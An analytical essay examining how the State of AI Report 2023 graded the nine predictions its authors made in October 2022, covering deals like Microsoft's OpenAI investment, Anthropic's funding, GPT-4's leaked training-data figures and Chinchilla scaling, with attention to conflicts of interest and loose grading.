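# The State of AI Report 2023 and its grading of the 2022 predictions

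## The nine predictions of October 2022 and their grades

The State of AI Report is a yearly survey of artificial intelligence, published as a long slide deck. Two investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, started it in 2018. It covers research, industry and politics, and has had a separate section on safety since 2022. Each edition ends with a short list of predictions for the next twelve months, which the following year's edition grades.

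On 11 October 2022, Benaich and Hogarth published nine predictions. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 12 October 2023, Benaich and a partly new team graded five of the predictions as hits, one as partial and three as misses.

Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* lists its first two editions in June and every later one in October. The predictions and their grades take up very little of the 2022 deck, which has 114 pages, or the 2023 deck, which has 163. Looking back for Air Street Press, his firm's publishing arm, Benaich described the report's aim as an "opinionated analysis" for practitioners who have no time to follow every branch of the field. The grading has a narrower purpose. On slide 4 of the 2023 *State of AI Report*, Benaich (2023) called it a performance review "to keep us honest".

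### Who made the predictions and who graded them

Benaich is the general partner of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and life science companies. He trained as a biologist and has a doctorate in cancer research. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and later Plural, an investment platform for European start-ups. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2022) lists two doctoral students, Othmane Sebbouh and Nitarshan Rajkumar, as research assistants (slide 4).

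Hogarth did not grade the predictions he had helped to write. On 18 June 2023, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced his appointment as chair of a new body for research on AI safety, which had an initial £100 million of public money and soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Benaich (2023) explained in *State of AI Report 2023*, the post that launched the new edition, that Hogarth had "stepped back from writing this year" because of the secondment. Benaich produced the edition with Sebbouh, who had also worked on the previous one, and two other Air Street colleagues, Alex Chalmers and Corina Gurau.

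One of the two forecasters graded the forecasts with people who worked for his firm, and no outside judge took part. Slide 159 of the 2023 deck includes thanks to many external reviewers for reviewing the deck as a whole, but it does not credit them with the grades.

### The list

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error, with rewards for success. Gato and Chinchilla are models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Gato is a single network that can do many different tasks. DeepMind used Chinchilla, a language model, to show that developers had been focusing too much on model size and too little on the amount of training text.

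GAFAM stands for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft. Slide 5 of the deck defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as machines that could match and then exceed human cognitive ability across all economically valuable tasks. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Biosafety laboratories handle dangerous pathogens under tiered containment rules.

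The table shortens the wording of the nine predictions from slide 108 of the 2022 deck but keeps every threshold. The grades come from slide 10 of the 2023 deck.

| No. | Prediction for the next twelve months | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepMind trains a multimodal RL model with 10 billion parameters, an order of magnitude larger than Gato | Miss |
| 2 | NVIDIA announces a strategic relationship with an AGI-focused organisation | Partial |
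| 3 | A state-of-the-art language model trains on 10 times more data points than Chinchilla, proving data-set scaling vs. parameter scaling | Hit |
| 4 | Generative audio tools emerge that attract over 100,000 developers by September 2023 | Hit |
| 5 | GAFAM invests more than $1 billion in an AGI or open source AI company (e.g. OpenAI) | Hit |
| 6 | Reality bites for semiconductor start-ups in the face of NVIDIA's dominance: a high-profile one shuts down or sells for less than 50% of its most recent valuation | Miss |
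| 7 | An elected politician in the UK, US or EU gives backing to a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biosafety labs | Miss |
| 8 | Dedicated AI alignment organisations receive more than $100 million of investment in the next year, as more people become aware of the risk | Hit |
| 9 | A start-up that makes AI models (e.g. OpenAI) and a major user-generated content site (e.g. Reddit) negotiate a commercial settlement that lets the start-up train on the site's content | Hit |

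Five of the nine predictions are about deals, funding or company failures, as one might expect from two investors. Only the first and third are about training a model.

Six of the predictions contain a number, which makes their grades easier to check if somebody publishes the figure. The grades for the other three, on NVIDIA, biosafety and content sites, depend on how one reads "strategic relationship", "backing" and "major user generated content site". Wording can also matter when a prediction has a number. The $100 million threshold is clear, but a grader still has to decide which companies count as dedicated alignment organisations.

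Benaich's team changed a few words when they copied the predictions onto the 2023 scorecard. "An order of magnitude larger than Gato" became "10x larger", and "as more people become aware" of the risk became "as we become aware". The rewording did not alter the conditions of any of the nine predictions. The team did loosen a condition one year later. A prediction from the 2023 list required a large AI company to acquire a chip company, and according to the running scorecard on the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* page, the 2024 deck broadened this to "acquires or builds".

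### How the grades work and what they add up to

Slide 10 of the 2023 deck lists the grades as YES, ~ and NO, each with a line or two of evidence. The running scorecard on the website uses the labels hit, partial and miss, and it still shows the same nine grades as in 2023.

The 2023 deck does not define a partial. The State of AI Report now publishes grading rules on its website, which define a partial as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". For example, the right event may have happened at the wrong size, or the right trend may have come about through a different company. Under the same rules, readers should treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", since the authors grade themselves. That advice seems slightly misplaced for the 2022 list, where five full hits make up nearly all of the score and the single partial is worth at most half a point.

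There are two ways to compute that score. The strict hit rate counts full hits only:

5 ÷ 9 = 0.556, or 56%.

The half-credit rate counts each partial as half a hit:

(5 + 0.5) ÷ 9 = 5.5 ÷ 9 = 0.611, or 61%.

The website's accuracy table gives the second figure for the 2022 list. Both figures are somewhat above the report's all-years record of 48% strict and 57% with half credit.

With only nine predictions, changing one grade can shift the success rate substantially. If a reader regrades one hit as a miss, the strict rate falls from 56% to 44% and the half-credit rate from 61% to 50%. Regrading two hits as partials lowers the strict rate to 33% and the half-credit rate to 50%. Benaich and Hogarth also attached no probabilities to their predictions, so the grades can't credit them for judging which events were more likely, and correctly predicting a near-certain event counts the same as correctly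 predicting an unlikely one.

Slide 108 of the 2022 deck gives all nine predictions a window of "the next 12 months", and the audio prediction has its own deadline of September 2023. A prediction that comes true late still counts as a miss in the tally, although Hogarth and Benaich have sometimes claimed late successes informally. On slide 10 of the 2022 deck, they went back to six predictions from 2018 to 2020 under the heading "better late than never!" and marked five "Yes" and one "Sort of". Five of those six are still misses on the running scorecard. The exception is the prediction that NVIDIA would fail to buy the chip designer Arm, which they had already counted as a hit.

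### What happened between the predictions and the grades

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 October 2022 | Benaich and Hogarth publish the nine predictions |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 |
| 18 June 2023 | The UK government announces Hogarth's appointment |
| 12 October 2023 | Benaich and his team publish the grades |

None of the nine predictions named a consumer chatbot. Two mentioned OpenAI, but only as an example, one of a company that might receive a large investment and the other of a start-up that might pay for training data. The only prediction about product uptake concerned audio tools, with uptake measured by the number of developers.

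Hogarth and Benaich did not foresee ChatGPT's free chat window or the number of people who would use it, though their 2022 deck had described the training method behind it. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview and a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions. Both rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the first model then trains to score well with the second. Slide 100 of the 2022 deck, in the safety section, was devoted to this method and InstructGPT. The model from which ChatGPT was developed, part of the GPT-3.5 series, also already existed inside OpenAI, having finished training in early 2022.

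The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022 and 100 million monthly users by the end of January, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram took two and a half years. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported for Reuters that UBS considered ChatGPT's growth the fastest of any consumer application in history. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* compared it with other popular apps and found that one, the mobile game Pokémon GO, had grown substantially faster. On slide 86 of the 2023 deck, Benaich's team more cautiously called ChatGPT "one of the fastest growing internet products".

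OpenAI followed in March with GPT-4, a more capable model offered to paying ChatGPT users. Capelouto (2023) reported the release that day in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*. In October, the 2023 deck described GPT-4 as the most generally capable AI model, without a serious rival.

The money came just as quickly. On slide 117, Benaich and his team put 2023 investment in generative AI companies, whose systems produce text, images or other content, at $18 billion, with data up to 2 October. This sum covers about nine months, so it does not exactly match the twelve-month period of the predictions. On slide 109, the team estimated that investment in AI companies would have fallen by 40% from the year before without the money for generative AI. Slide 94 shows that ChatGPT and similar apps kept a smaller share of their users than YouTube, Instagram, TikTok or WhatsApp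 did.

In the 2023 launch post, Benaich wrote that the advances in language models had "caught both the AI community and wider world by surprise". In his later history for Air Street Press, he wrote that the boom would not have surprised loyal readers, since the report had followed the precursors of these models from 2018, but that "none of us predicted the sheer intensity of the disruption to incumbents". The 2022 deck supports both parts of the later account, because it covered the research well but its predictions missed the product that dominated the year they were meant for.

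### The authors' financial interests

Both authors invested in companies of the kind the predictions describe, and both the 2022 and 2023 reports include a declaration of conflicts of interest. On slide 111 of the 2022 report, Hogarth declared that he was an angel investor in two firms the report mentions, the AI developer Anthropic and the defence company Helsing. Benaich linked to the list of companies on Air Street's website. The 2023 declaration, on slide 160, contains only that link.

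Hogarth's stake matters for the prediction about alignment funding because Benaich's team later graded that prediction a hit based on money Anthropic raised in September 2023. By then Hogarth had nothing to gain from the fundraising. He had agreed to sell his holdings in companies within the taskforce's work, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that the price was fixed at their value in June 2023, when he became chair.

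The same register lists the stakes Hogarth held in Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI when he was appointed. Hogarth and Benaich devoted slide 106 of the 2022 deck to Conjecture, which they described as the first well-funded start-up working purely on AGI alignment, but the declaration five slides later does not mention it. The register gives no purchase dates, so Hogarth may have bought his Conjecture shares after October 2022.

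Benaich graded the predictions, so his interests bear on the grades more directly. His review of 2023 for Air Street Press lists Adept, a company that builds AI assistants for office software, in Air Street's portfolio. Adept is one of three companies that the 2023 scorecard cites as evidence for the partial grade on the NVIDIA prediction. Slide 10 does not mention the connection, and readers have to follow the link on slide 160 to find it.

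## Predictions graded on announced deals and funding rounds

Benaich's team graded four of the nine predictions based on deals between companies or money companies had raised. It marked three of them correct and gave the fourth the scorecard's only partial grade. Such announcements are easy to find, but they often include only a maximum amount or no amount at all.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The fifth prediction was that one of the GAFAM companies would invest more than $1 billion in "an AGI or open source AI company (e.g. OpenAI)". On slide 10 of the 2023 deck, Benaich and his team graded it a hit because Microsoft "invested a further $10B into OpenAI in Jan. 2023".

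The $10 billion figure came from the press, not from Microsoft. On 23 January 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" without naming a sum, and OpenAI (2023) used nearly the same words. DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted the omission that day. Two weeks earlier, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) had cited unnamed people who said Microsoft was discussing a $10 billion investment in a round that would value OpenAI at $29 billion. Under the reported terms, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its money, and would then hold a 49% stake. Semafor warned that the terms and the amount could still change.

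The figure turned out to be right. In October 2024, as GeekWire reported, Microsoft disclosed for the first time that it had made "total funding commitments of $13 billion" to OpenAI. Quartz (2026), covering the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, broke the total down into $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023:

$13 billion − $1 billion − $2 billion = $10 billion.

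"Invested" is slightly too strong a word for what happened in January 2023, because Microsoft committed the money then and paid it over several years. According to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion by 31 March 2026. The grade still holds because "multibillion" is above the threshold on any reading, and only someone who insisted that more than $1 billion change hands by October 2023 could object. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* is a later, more careful account that repeats Microsoft's own phrase and leaves out the $10 billion, although the running scorecard on the same website still includes it.

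Much of the money was also bound to come back to Microsoft. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the agreements commit the AI developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which they called "circular spending". The deal was still an investment in the ordinary sense, because Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's profits, but it was also partly an advance sale of computing power.

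The announcement came less than two months after ChatGPT's release, but the talks had begun before it, so the deal was not a result of ChatGPT and the prediction was not just lucky. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) relayed reports from 20 October 2022 that the two companies were in "advanced talks", nine days after Benaich and Hogarth published their list and almost six weeks before ChatGPT's release. GeekWire, drawing on documents from Musk's lawsuit, reported an internal email from April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. In it, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, worried that Microsoft might become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. Negotiations began that summer, according to GeekWire's reading of the court filings. In the same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees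 that the company needed $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion.

Benaich and Hogarth were predicting a deal that was already under negotiation, though the press had not yet reported the talks. A second large investment by Microsoft was a reasonable guess from public evidence, and probably one of the safer predictions on the list. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the summary of the 2022 deck noted that big technology companies were forming large partnerships with "A(G)I startups". Benaich and Hogarth still deserve credit for naming the right company as their example.

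Microsoft has profited from the deal. According to GeekWire's coverage of the trial, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, Microsoft told investors that it had "roughly 10Xed" its investment and that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services. Microsoft now holds about 27% of OpenAI. The two companies have also become less dependent on each other. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* reported that Microsoft had given up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and launched three competing models.

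### Anthropic and the meaning of "alignment organisation"

The eighth prediction was that more than $100 million would go to "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year, as more people became aware of the risk of letting AI capabilities run ahead of safety. Benaich's team graded it correct, citing only that Anthropic, "an AI safety and research company", had raised up to $4 billion in September 2023. Amazon was the investor in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

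Amazon's investment clearly passed the $100 million threshold. "Up to $4 billion" was a maximum, but McKay, in *Amazon Announces Strategic Collaboration with Anthropic*, put the initial investment at $1.25 billion, more than twelve times the threshold. Confino (2023), in *What is Anthropic?*, also mentioned $300 million from Google, and the FTC staff cited a later press report that put Google's investments earlier in 2023 at $550 million. The State of AI Report's page on its successful predictions now cites a $450 million round from May 2023 instead of Amazon's investment. These sums may overlap, so they can't simply be added together, but each is more than $100 million.

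The remaining question is whether Anthropic was a dedicated alignment organisation, and the 2022 deck supports both answers. Slide 99 compares funding for AI safety with funding for AI capabilities. In a footnote, Benaich and Hogarth explained that they had counted Anthropic's fundraising as safety money and that of Adept, Cohere, Inflection and three other companies as capabilities money. They made this distinction a year before the grading, so Benaich's team did not broaden the category afterwards to mark the prediction correct.

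Seven slides later, however, the deck describes Conjecture as the first well-funded start-up purely for alignment. Anthropic was founded earlier and had far more money, so it can't have counted as purely an alignment company. The slide includes Anthropic in a trend of "new AGI focused labs taking alignment research more seriously". Benaich and Hogarth also predicted in 2021 that Anthropic would establish itself as "a third pole of AGI research", and later graded that prediction a miss.

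Amazon's investment in Anthropic would satisfy the fifth prediction if Anthropic was an AGI lab, because Amazon is one of the GAFAM companies and even its first $1.25 billion exceeded the $1 billion threshold. A grader could then have counted one deal as two hits by treating Anthropic as an AGI company for one prediction and as an alignment organisation for the other. Benaich's team avoided this by citing only Microsoft for the fifth prediction.

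On the narrow reading, only organizations that work solely on alignment or safety count, such as Conjecture and the non-profit research groups. Slide 10 contains no total for them, so it can't show that the prediction came true in this sense. There are reasons to doubt that they received $100 million of new money. Conjecture had raised "millions", according to the 2022 deck, and Benaich and Hogarth named two main sources of safety funding on slide 99: Open Philanthropy, backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the FTX Foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, one month into the forecast window, so the FTX Foundation's funding was gone for almost the whole year.

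A compromise would be to count only the part of Anthropic's money that paid for safety research. To reach $100 million, that part would have to be 2.5% of Amazon's full $4 billion, 8% of the initial $1.25 billion or 22% of the $450 million round. The first two shares seem easy to reach for a company with a large safety team, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic gave a breakdown when they announced the deal. The prediction was also about investment in dedicated organisations, and a safety department inside a developer of commercial models isn't a dedicated organisation.

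The last part of the prediction attributes the funding to growing awareness of risk. Awareness certainly grew, and Benaich's team wrote in the summary of the 2023 deck that the debate about existential risk had reached the mainstream for the first time. It is much harder to show that Amazon invested because of this awareness. Amazon presented the deal mainly as one about cloud services and chips, in which Anthropic would train its models on Amazon's processors, run most of its computing on Amazon's cloud and sell access to its models there. The release does mention "safer generative artificial intelligence", but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke about improving customer experiences. Ludlow, Day and Bass (2023), in *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic*, described Amazon as playing catch-up in generative AI.

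Anthropic gave safety more weight. In *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, it said the money and chips would help it continue "advancing the frontier of AI safety and research", and it promised to test new models for risks before releasing them. It also said that training state-of-the-art models takes extensive resources. Anthropic treated safety research and building more capable models as parts of one programme, so its fundraising fits badly into a prediction that sets capabilities against safety. The $450 million round is slightly better evidence on this point because, as the State of AI Report notes, Anthropic said it would support further safety research. However, Anthropic's plans for the money do not establish its investors' motives.

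Slide 123 includes the UK government's initial £100 million for Hogarth's taskforce, worth more than $100 million throughout 2023. This was a better example of money following concern about risk, but Benaich's team did not use it. Grading Hogarth's prediction a hit because of his own budget would have been awkward, and a government unit that assesses AI risks is not obviously an alignment organisation. Even so, the taskforce was not selling a chatbot, and its link to growing concern about AI is much clearer than that of Amazon's investment.

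Grading the prediction a hit is consistent with how Benaich and Hogarth classified Anthropic in their funding chart. On the ordinary meaning of "dedicated", a partial grade would have been fairer, since Anthropic took alignment seriously but received the money mostly to build and sell better models. Later investments have followed the same pattern. Google agreed to invest up to another $2 billion two weeks after the 2023 deck appeared. When Amazon announced another $4 billion in November 2024, it again cited Claude's popularity among its cloud customers, and Anthropic made Amazon its primary partner for training as well.

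### Shutterstock, Reddit and user-generated content

Benaich and Hogarth's ninth prediction was that a major site for user-generated content, such as Reddit, would negotiate a "commercial settlement" with an AI start-up that wanted to train on its content. The State of AI Report 2023 graded this a hit, citing a July 2023 agreement in which Shutterstock, a stock media library, gave OpenAI a six-year licence to train on its images, videos, music and their metadata.

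The deal meets most of the prediction's conditions, since Shutterstock is a major site, OpenAI was the start-up named, and the licence was for training. It is less clear that Shutterstock's library is "user generated content". Outside contributors make most of it, so it arguably qualifies, but photographers upload their pictures to sell licences, while people on Reddit write posts for one another and don't expect a buyer. Benaich and his team introduced Shutterstock on slide 95 as "a leading stock multimedia provider".

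The distinction matters because Shutterstock already sold licences to pictures, and OpenAI was a new kind of customer for them. A discussion site charging AI companies for its users' conversations would have changed how such sites make money. It is also doubtful that the Shutterstock deal was new. According to slide 10, OpenAI secured access to "additional" training data, which implies that it already had some. The two companies had also been working together since at least October 2022, when Shutterstock announced that it would offer images made with OpenAI's DALL-E.

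"Settlement" is also a loose fit if it means the end of a dispute, because Shutterstock had no dispute with OpenAI. Its competitor Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in February 2023. But Benaich and Hogarth may have meant only a commercial agreement, and it would be harsh to mark them down for the word.

On slide 96, under the same prediction, Benaich's team added a second deal from July 2023. The Associated Press let OpenAI use part of its archive of news stories, which goes back to 1985, in return for access to OpenAI's technology and expertise. A news agency's reporting is even further from user-generated content than a stock library's pictures, so the two deals are weak evidence that sites like Reddit had begun to sell training data, though they are good evidence that AI companies had begun to pay for it.

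In February 2024, Reddit announced an agreement that gave Google access to its posts, and Reuters reported a price of about $60 million a year. In the filing for its stock market listing that month, Reddit valued the data licences it had signed in January at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. This deal does not quite fit the prediction either, because Google is not a start-up. On 16 May 2024, Reddit announced a partnership that let OpenAI bring Reddit content into ChatGPT, but it did not give a price. Benaich and Hogarth had used Reddit and OpenAI as the examples in their prediction, but this agreement came seven months after the forecast window closed.

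Under the website's grading rules, the Shutterstock deal looks like a partial, because the trend involved a different company from the one predicted. Benaich and Hogarth saw before most people that training data would be bought and sold, but the State of AI Report 2023 graded their prediction a hit when the more specific event they predicted had not yet happened.

### NVIDIA and the AGI companies

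Benaich's team was stricter about the second prediction, that NVIDIA would announce "a strategic relationship with an AGI focused organisation". NVIDIA designs the chips that most AI developers use to train their models. The team graded the prediction as partial because NVIDIA had increased its investments across many such organisations, including Cohere, Inflection AI and Adept, instead of forming one relationship.

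Taken literally, this reason supports a hit. The prediction was for a relationship with one AGI-focused organisation and did not exclude others, so it would still be correct if NVIDIA formed strategic relationships with three. The grade makes more sense if Benaich and Hogarth had in mind something like Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which a large company ties itself closely to a single laboratory. They may well have meant this, but they didn't write it, so readers can't grade the prediction on that basis.

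A better argument for the partial grade is that buying shares in a company does not always create a strategic relationship. NVIDIA invested widely in 2023. Slide 118 lists its stakes in the drug discovery company Recursion and the video company Synthesia alongside those in Cohere and Adept, and describes them together as a "multi-pronged land-grab on AI". NVIDIA also supported CoreWeave and Lambda, specialised cloud companies that rent out its chips, and launched its own services for drug discovery and visual design. It may have backed so many customers more to create demand for its chips than to form close partnerships. On this view, NVIDIA did make the investments, but its relationship with each company was too shallow to count as strategic.

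There is also some doubt about the AGI label. Slide 10 presents Adept as an AGI-focused organisation, but slide 118 gives its field as "process automation". Benaich and Hogarth's 2022 deck combined the two descriptions, calling Adept a company "focused on AGI via software tool use automation". Cohere, which slide 118 lists under language models, is a similar case. Benaich's team raised neither objection on the scorecard. It gave only the number of relationships as the reason for its grade, and on that basis the grade was too low.

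NVIDIA later announced deals to which these doubts don't apply. On 22 September 2025, it signed a letter of intent with OpenAI for what both companies called a strategic partnership. NVIDIA planned to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of its systems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a smaller NVIDIA investment of $30 billion. In November 2025, NVIDIA had also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to running its models on NVIDIA's chips in Microsoft's cloud. Benaich's team seems to have found such close ties lacking in 2023. NVIDIA formed them about two years after the forecast window had closed, and again with more than one partner.

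## Predictions graded on research papers, leaked figures and user counts

Companies say much less about how they train their models and who uses their products than about their deals, and three of the nine predictions depended on such details. Benaich's team graded one a hit because of leaked figures, another a hit because of two companies' claims about their users, and the third a miss because it knew of no published research.

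### What Chinchilla showed

The third prediction was that a state-of-the-art language model would train on ten times more data points than Chinchilla, "proving data-set scaling vs. parameter scaling". Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the threshold was 14 trillion.

DeepMind built Chinchilla to test how a developer should spend a fixed training budget. The number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a language model is roughly:

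training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A developer who doubles the parameters on the same budget therefore has to halve the tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues looked for the best split by training more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. For every budget, the loss (the model's error in predicting text) was lowest at a middle size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too little text.

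In another method, they fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The other constants come from the experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows, so increasing only the model size or only the data eventually stops helping.

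All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times (√10). Earlier research at OpenAI had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for the same increase. Most large models of the time had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Chinchilla was the test of this result against Gopher, an older and larger DeepMind model:

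Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations

Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

The formula is approximate, and Hoffmann and colleagues treated the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

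Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Under that rule, 14 trillion tokens would suit a model with 700 billion parameters, ten times as many as Chinchilla, and training it would take 100 times the compute. A developer who followed the Chinchilla paper would therefore have increased both data and parameters, whereas the prediction treated them as alternatives.

### The leaked figures for GPT-4

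Benaich's team graded the prediction a hit because GPT-4 was "reportedly" trained on 13 trillion tokens. The entry on slide 10 begins "We don't know for sure", and slide 16 quotes OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-4's size, training compute or data. Meta's Llama 2, the only openly documented model in the entry, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, just 1.4 times as many as Chinchilla.

The figure for GPT-4 falls short as well:

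13 trillion ÷ 1.4 trillion = 9.3.

Benaich and his team printed this result on slide 27, after grading a prediction of "10x" correct on slide 10. Even if "about 13 trillion" was rounded down from 13.4 trillion, the ratio would be only 9.6.

The number comes from the newsletter SemiAnalysis. In the free part of *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, but they kept the details for subscribers. Those details soon leaked on Twitter, and The Decoder summarised them in *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

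Slide 27 also repeats a rumour from George Hotz, founder of the start-up tiny corp, which Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, supposedly "confirmed". The Decoder quoted Chintala as writing only that he "might have heard the same". Hotz described eight sets of 220 billion parameters and the SemiAnalysis leak described sixteen sets of about 111 billion, so both totals are nearly 1.8 trillion. This agreement is some evidence for the total, but both accounts may come from the same gossip. Hotz's remark was also about the model's size, not its training data.

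The 13 trillion tokens also include repeats. According to *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, a summary of the leak on LMU Munich's website, they "include epochs and are not unique". An epoch is one full pass through a data set, so GPT-4 saw less than 13 trillion tokens of different text. The repetition probably did the model little harm. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the same data gave almost the same loss as new data. But the prediction was about "data points", and a document read twice is still one data point. Without the repeats, GPT-4 falls even further short of ten times Chinchilla's data.

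Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens cover only the main training run on text, so there is only a weak case for counting the roughly 2 trillion tokens that OpenAI reportedly used afterwards to fine-tune GPT-4's image component. Counting them would bring GPT-4's total to 15 trillion, or 10.7 times Chinchilla's, which is enough to reach the threshold. Benaich's team did not make this argument.

### Data against parameters

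The second half of the prediction was less accurate, because GPT-4 reportedly had about 26 times as many parameters as Chinchilla but only 9.3 times as many training tokens.

The comparison is complicated because GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The LMU Munich summary gives about 280 billion parameters in use at a time. By that count, GPT-4 was four times the size of Chinchilla, and its training data was larger by an even greater factor.

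| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Multiple of Chinchilla's tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 20 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 1.4 | 29 |
| GPT-4 (leaked), all parameters | 1.8 trillion | 13 trillion | 9.3 | 7 |
| GPT-4 (leaked), parameters in use | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 9.3 | 46 |
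| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 10.7 | 214 |

Neither count shows that scaling data works better than scaling parameters. Chinchilla was good evidence because DeepMind held compute roughly constant and changed how it was split between parameters and data. If the leak is right, GPT-4 used about 37 times Chinchilla's compute, with more parameters and more data, so nobody can tell from its success which of these mattered most.

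### A model that had already finished training

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. Benaich and Hogarth published their prediction in October. If GPT-4's training run fulfilled the prediction, that run had ended about two months before the forecast window opened.

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known this, and the model was released within the window, in March 2023. The two forecasters deserve some credit for predicting something that was still secret. But they predicted that a model would be trained, not that one would be released, and the scorecard does not mention the August date.

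A partial would have been fairer, because the direction was right but 9.3 is less than ten. A strict grader could also justify a miss, because the evidence was a leak and the training happened too early.

Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, six months after the grading, seems to have been the first openly documented model trained on more than 14 trillion tokens. In February, NVIDIA had used only 8 trillion for the model in its *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (2024). *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives 15 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. That version was much closer to what Benaich and Hogarth had described, since it was the same size as Chinchilla and was trained on more than ten times as much data.

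Developers have continued in this direction. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compares 257 models and finds a median of 210 tokens per parameter for those with 10 to 100 billion parameters, excluding mixtures of experts. The median is about 6,800 for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget, so training on more data does not show that the ratio was wrong. A company also pays each time somebody uses the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens for users. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data instead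 would cut total compute by 28%. Benaich and Hogarth were right that data sets would grow enormously relative to models, but a large part of the reason was the cost of serving users.

### Audio tools and their developers

The fourth prediction was that generative audio tools would attract over 100,000 developers by September 2023. Benaich and his team graded it a hit because ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, which both sell synthetic voices, each claimed more than a million users since launch.

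A developer builds a tool into other software, usually through a programming interface, so someone who only types a script into a website and downloads a voice-over is a user but not a developer. Benaich and Hogarth seem to have known the difference. On slide 51 of the 2022 deck, they wrote that NVIDIA had over 3 million developers on its platform, which can't mean everyone who owns a computer with an NVIDIA chip.

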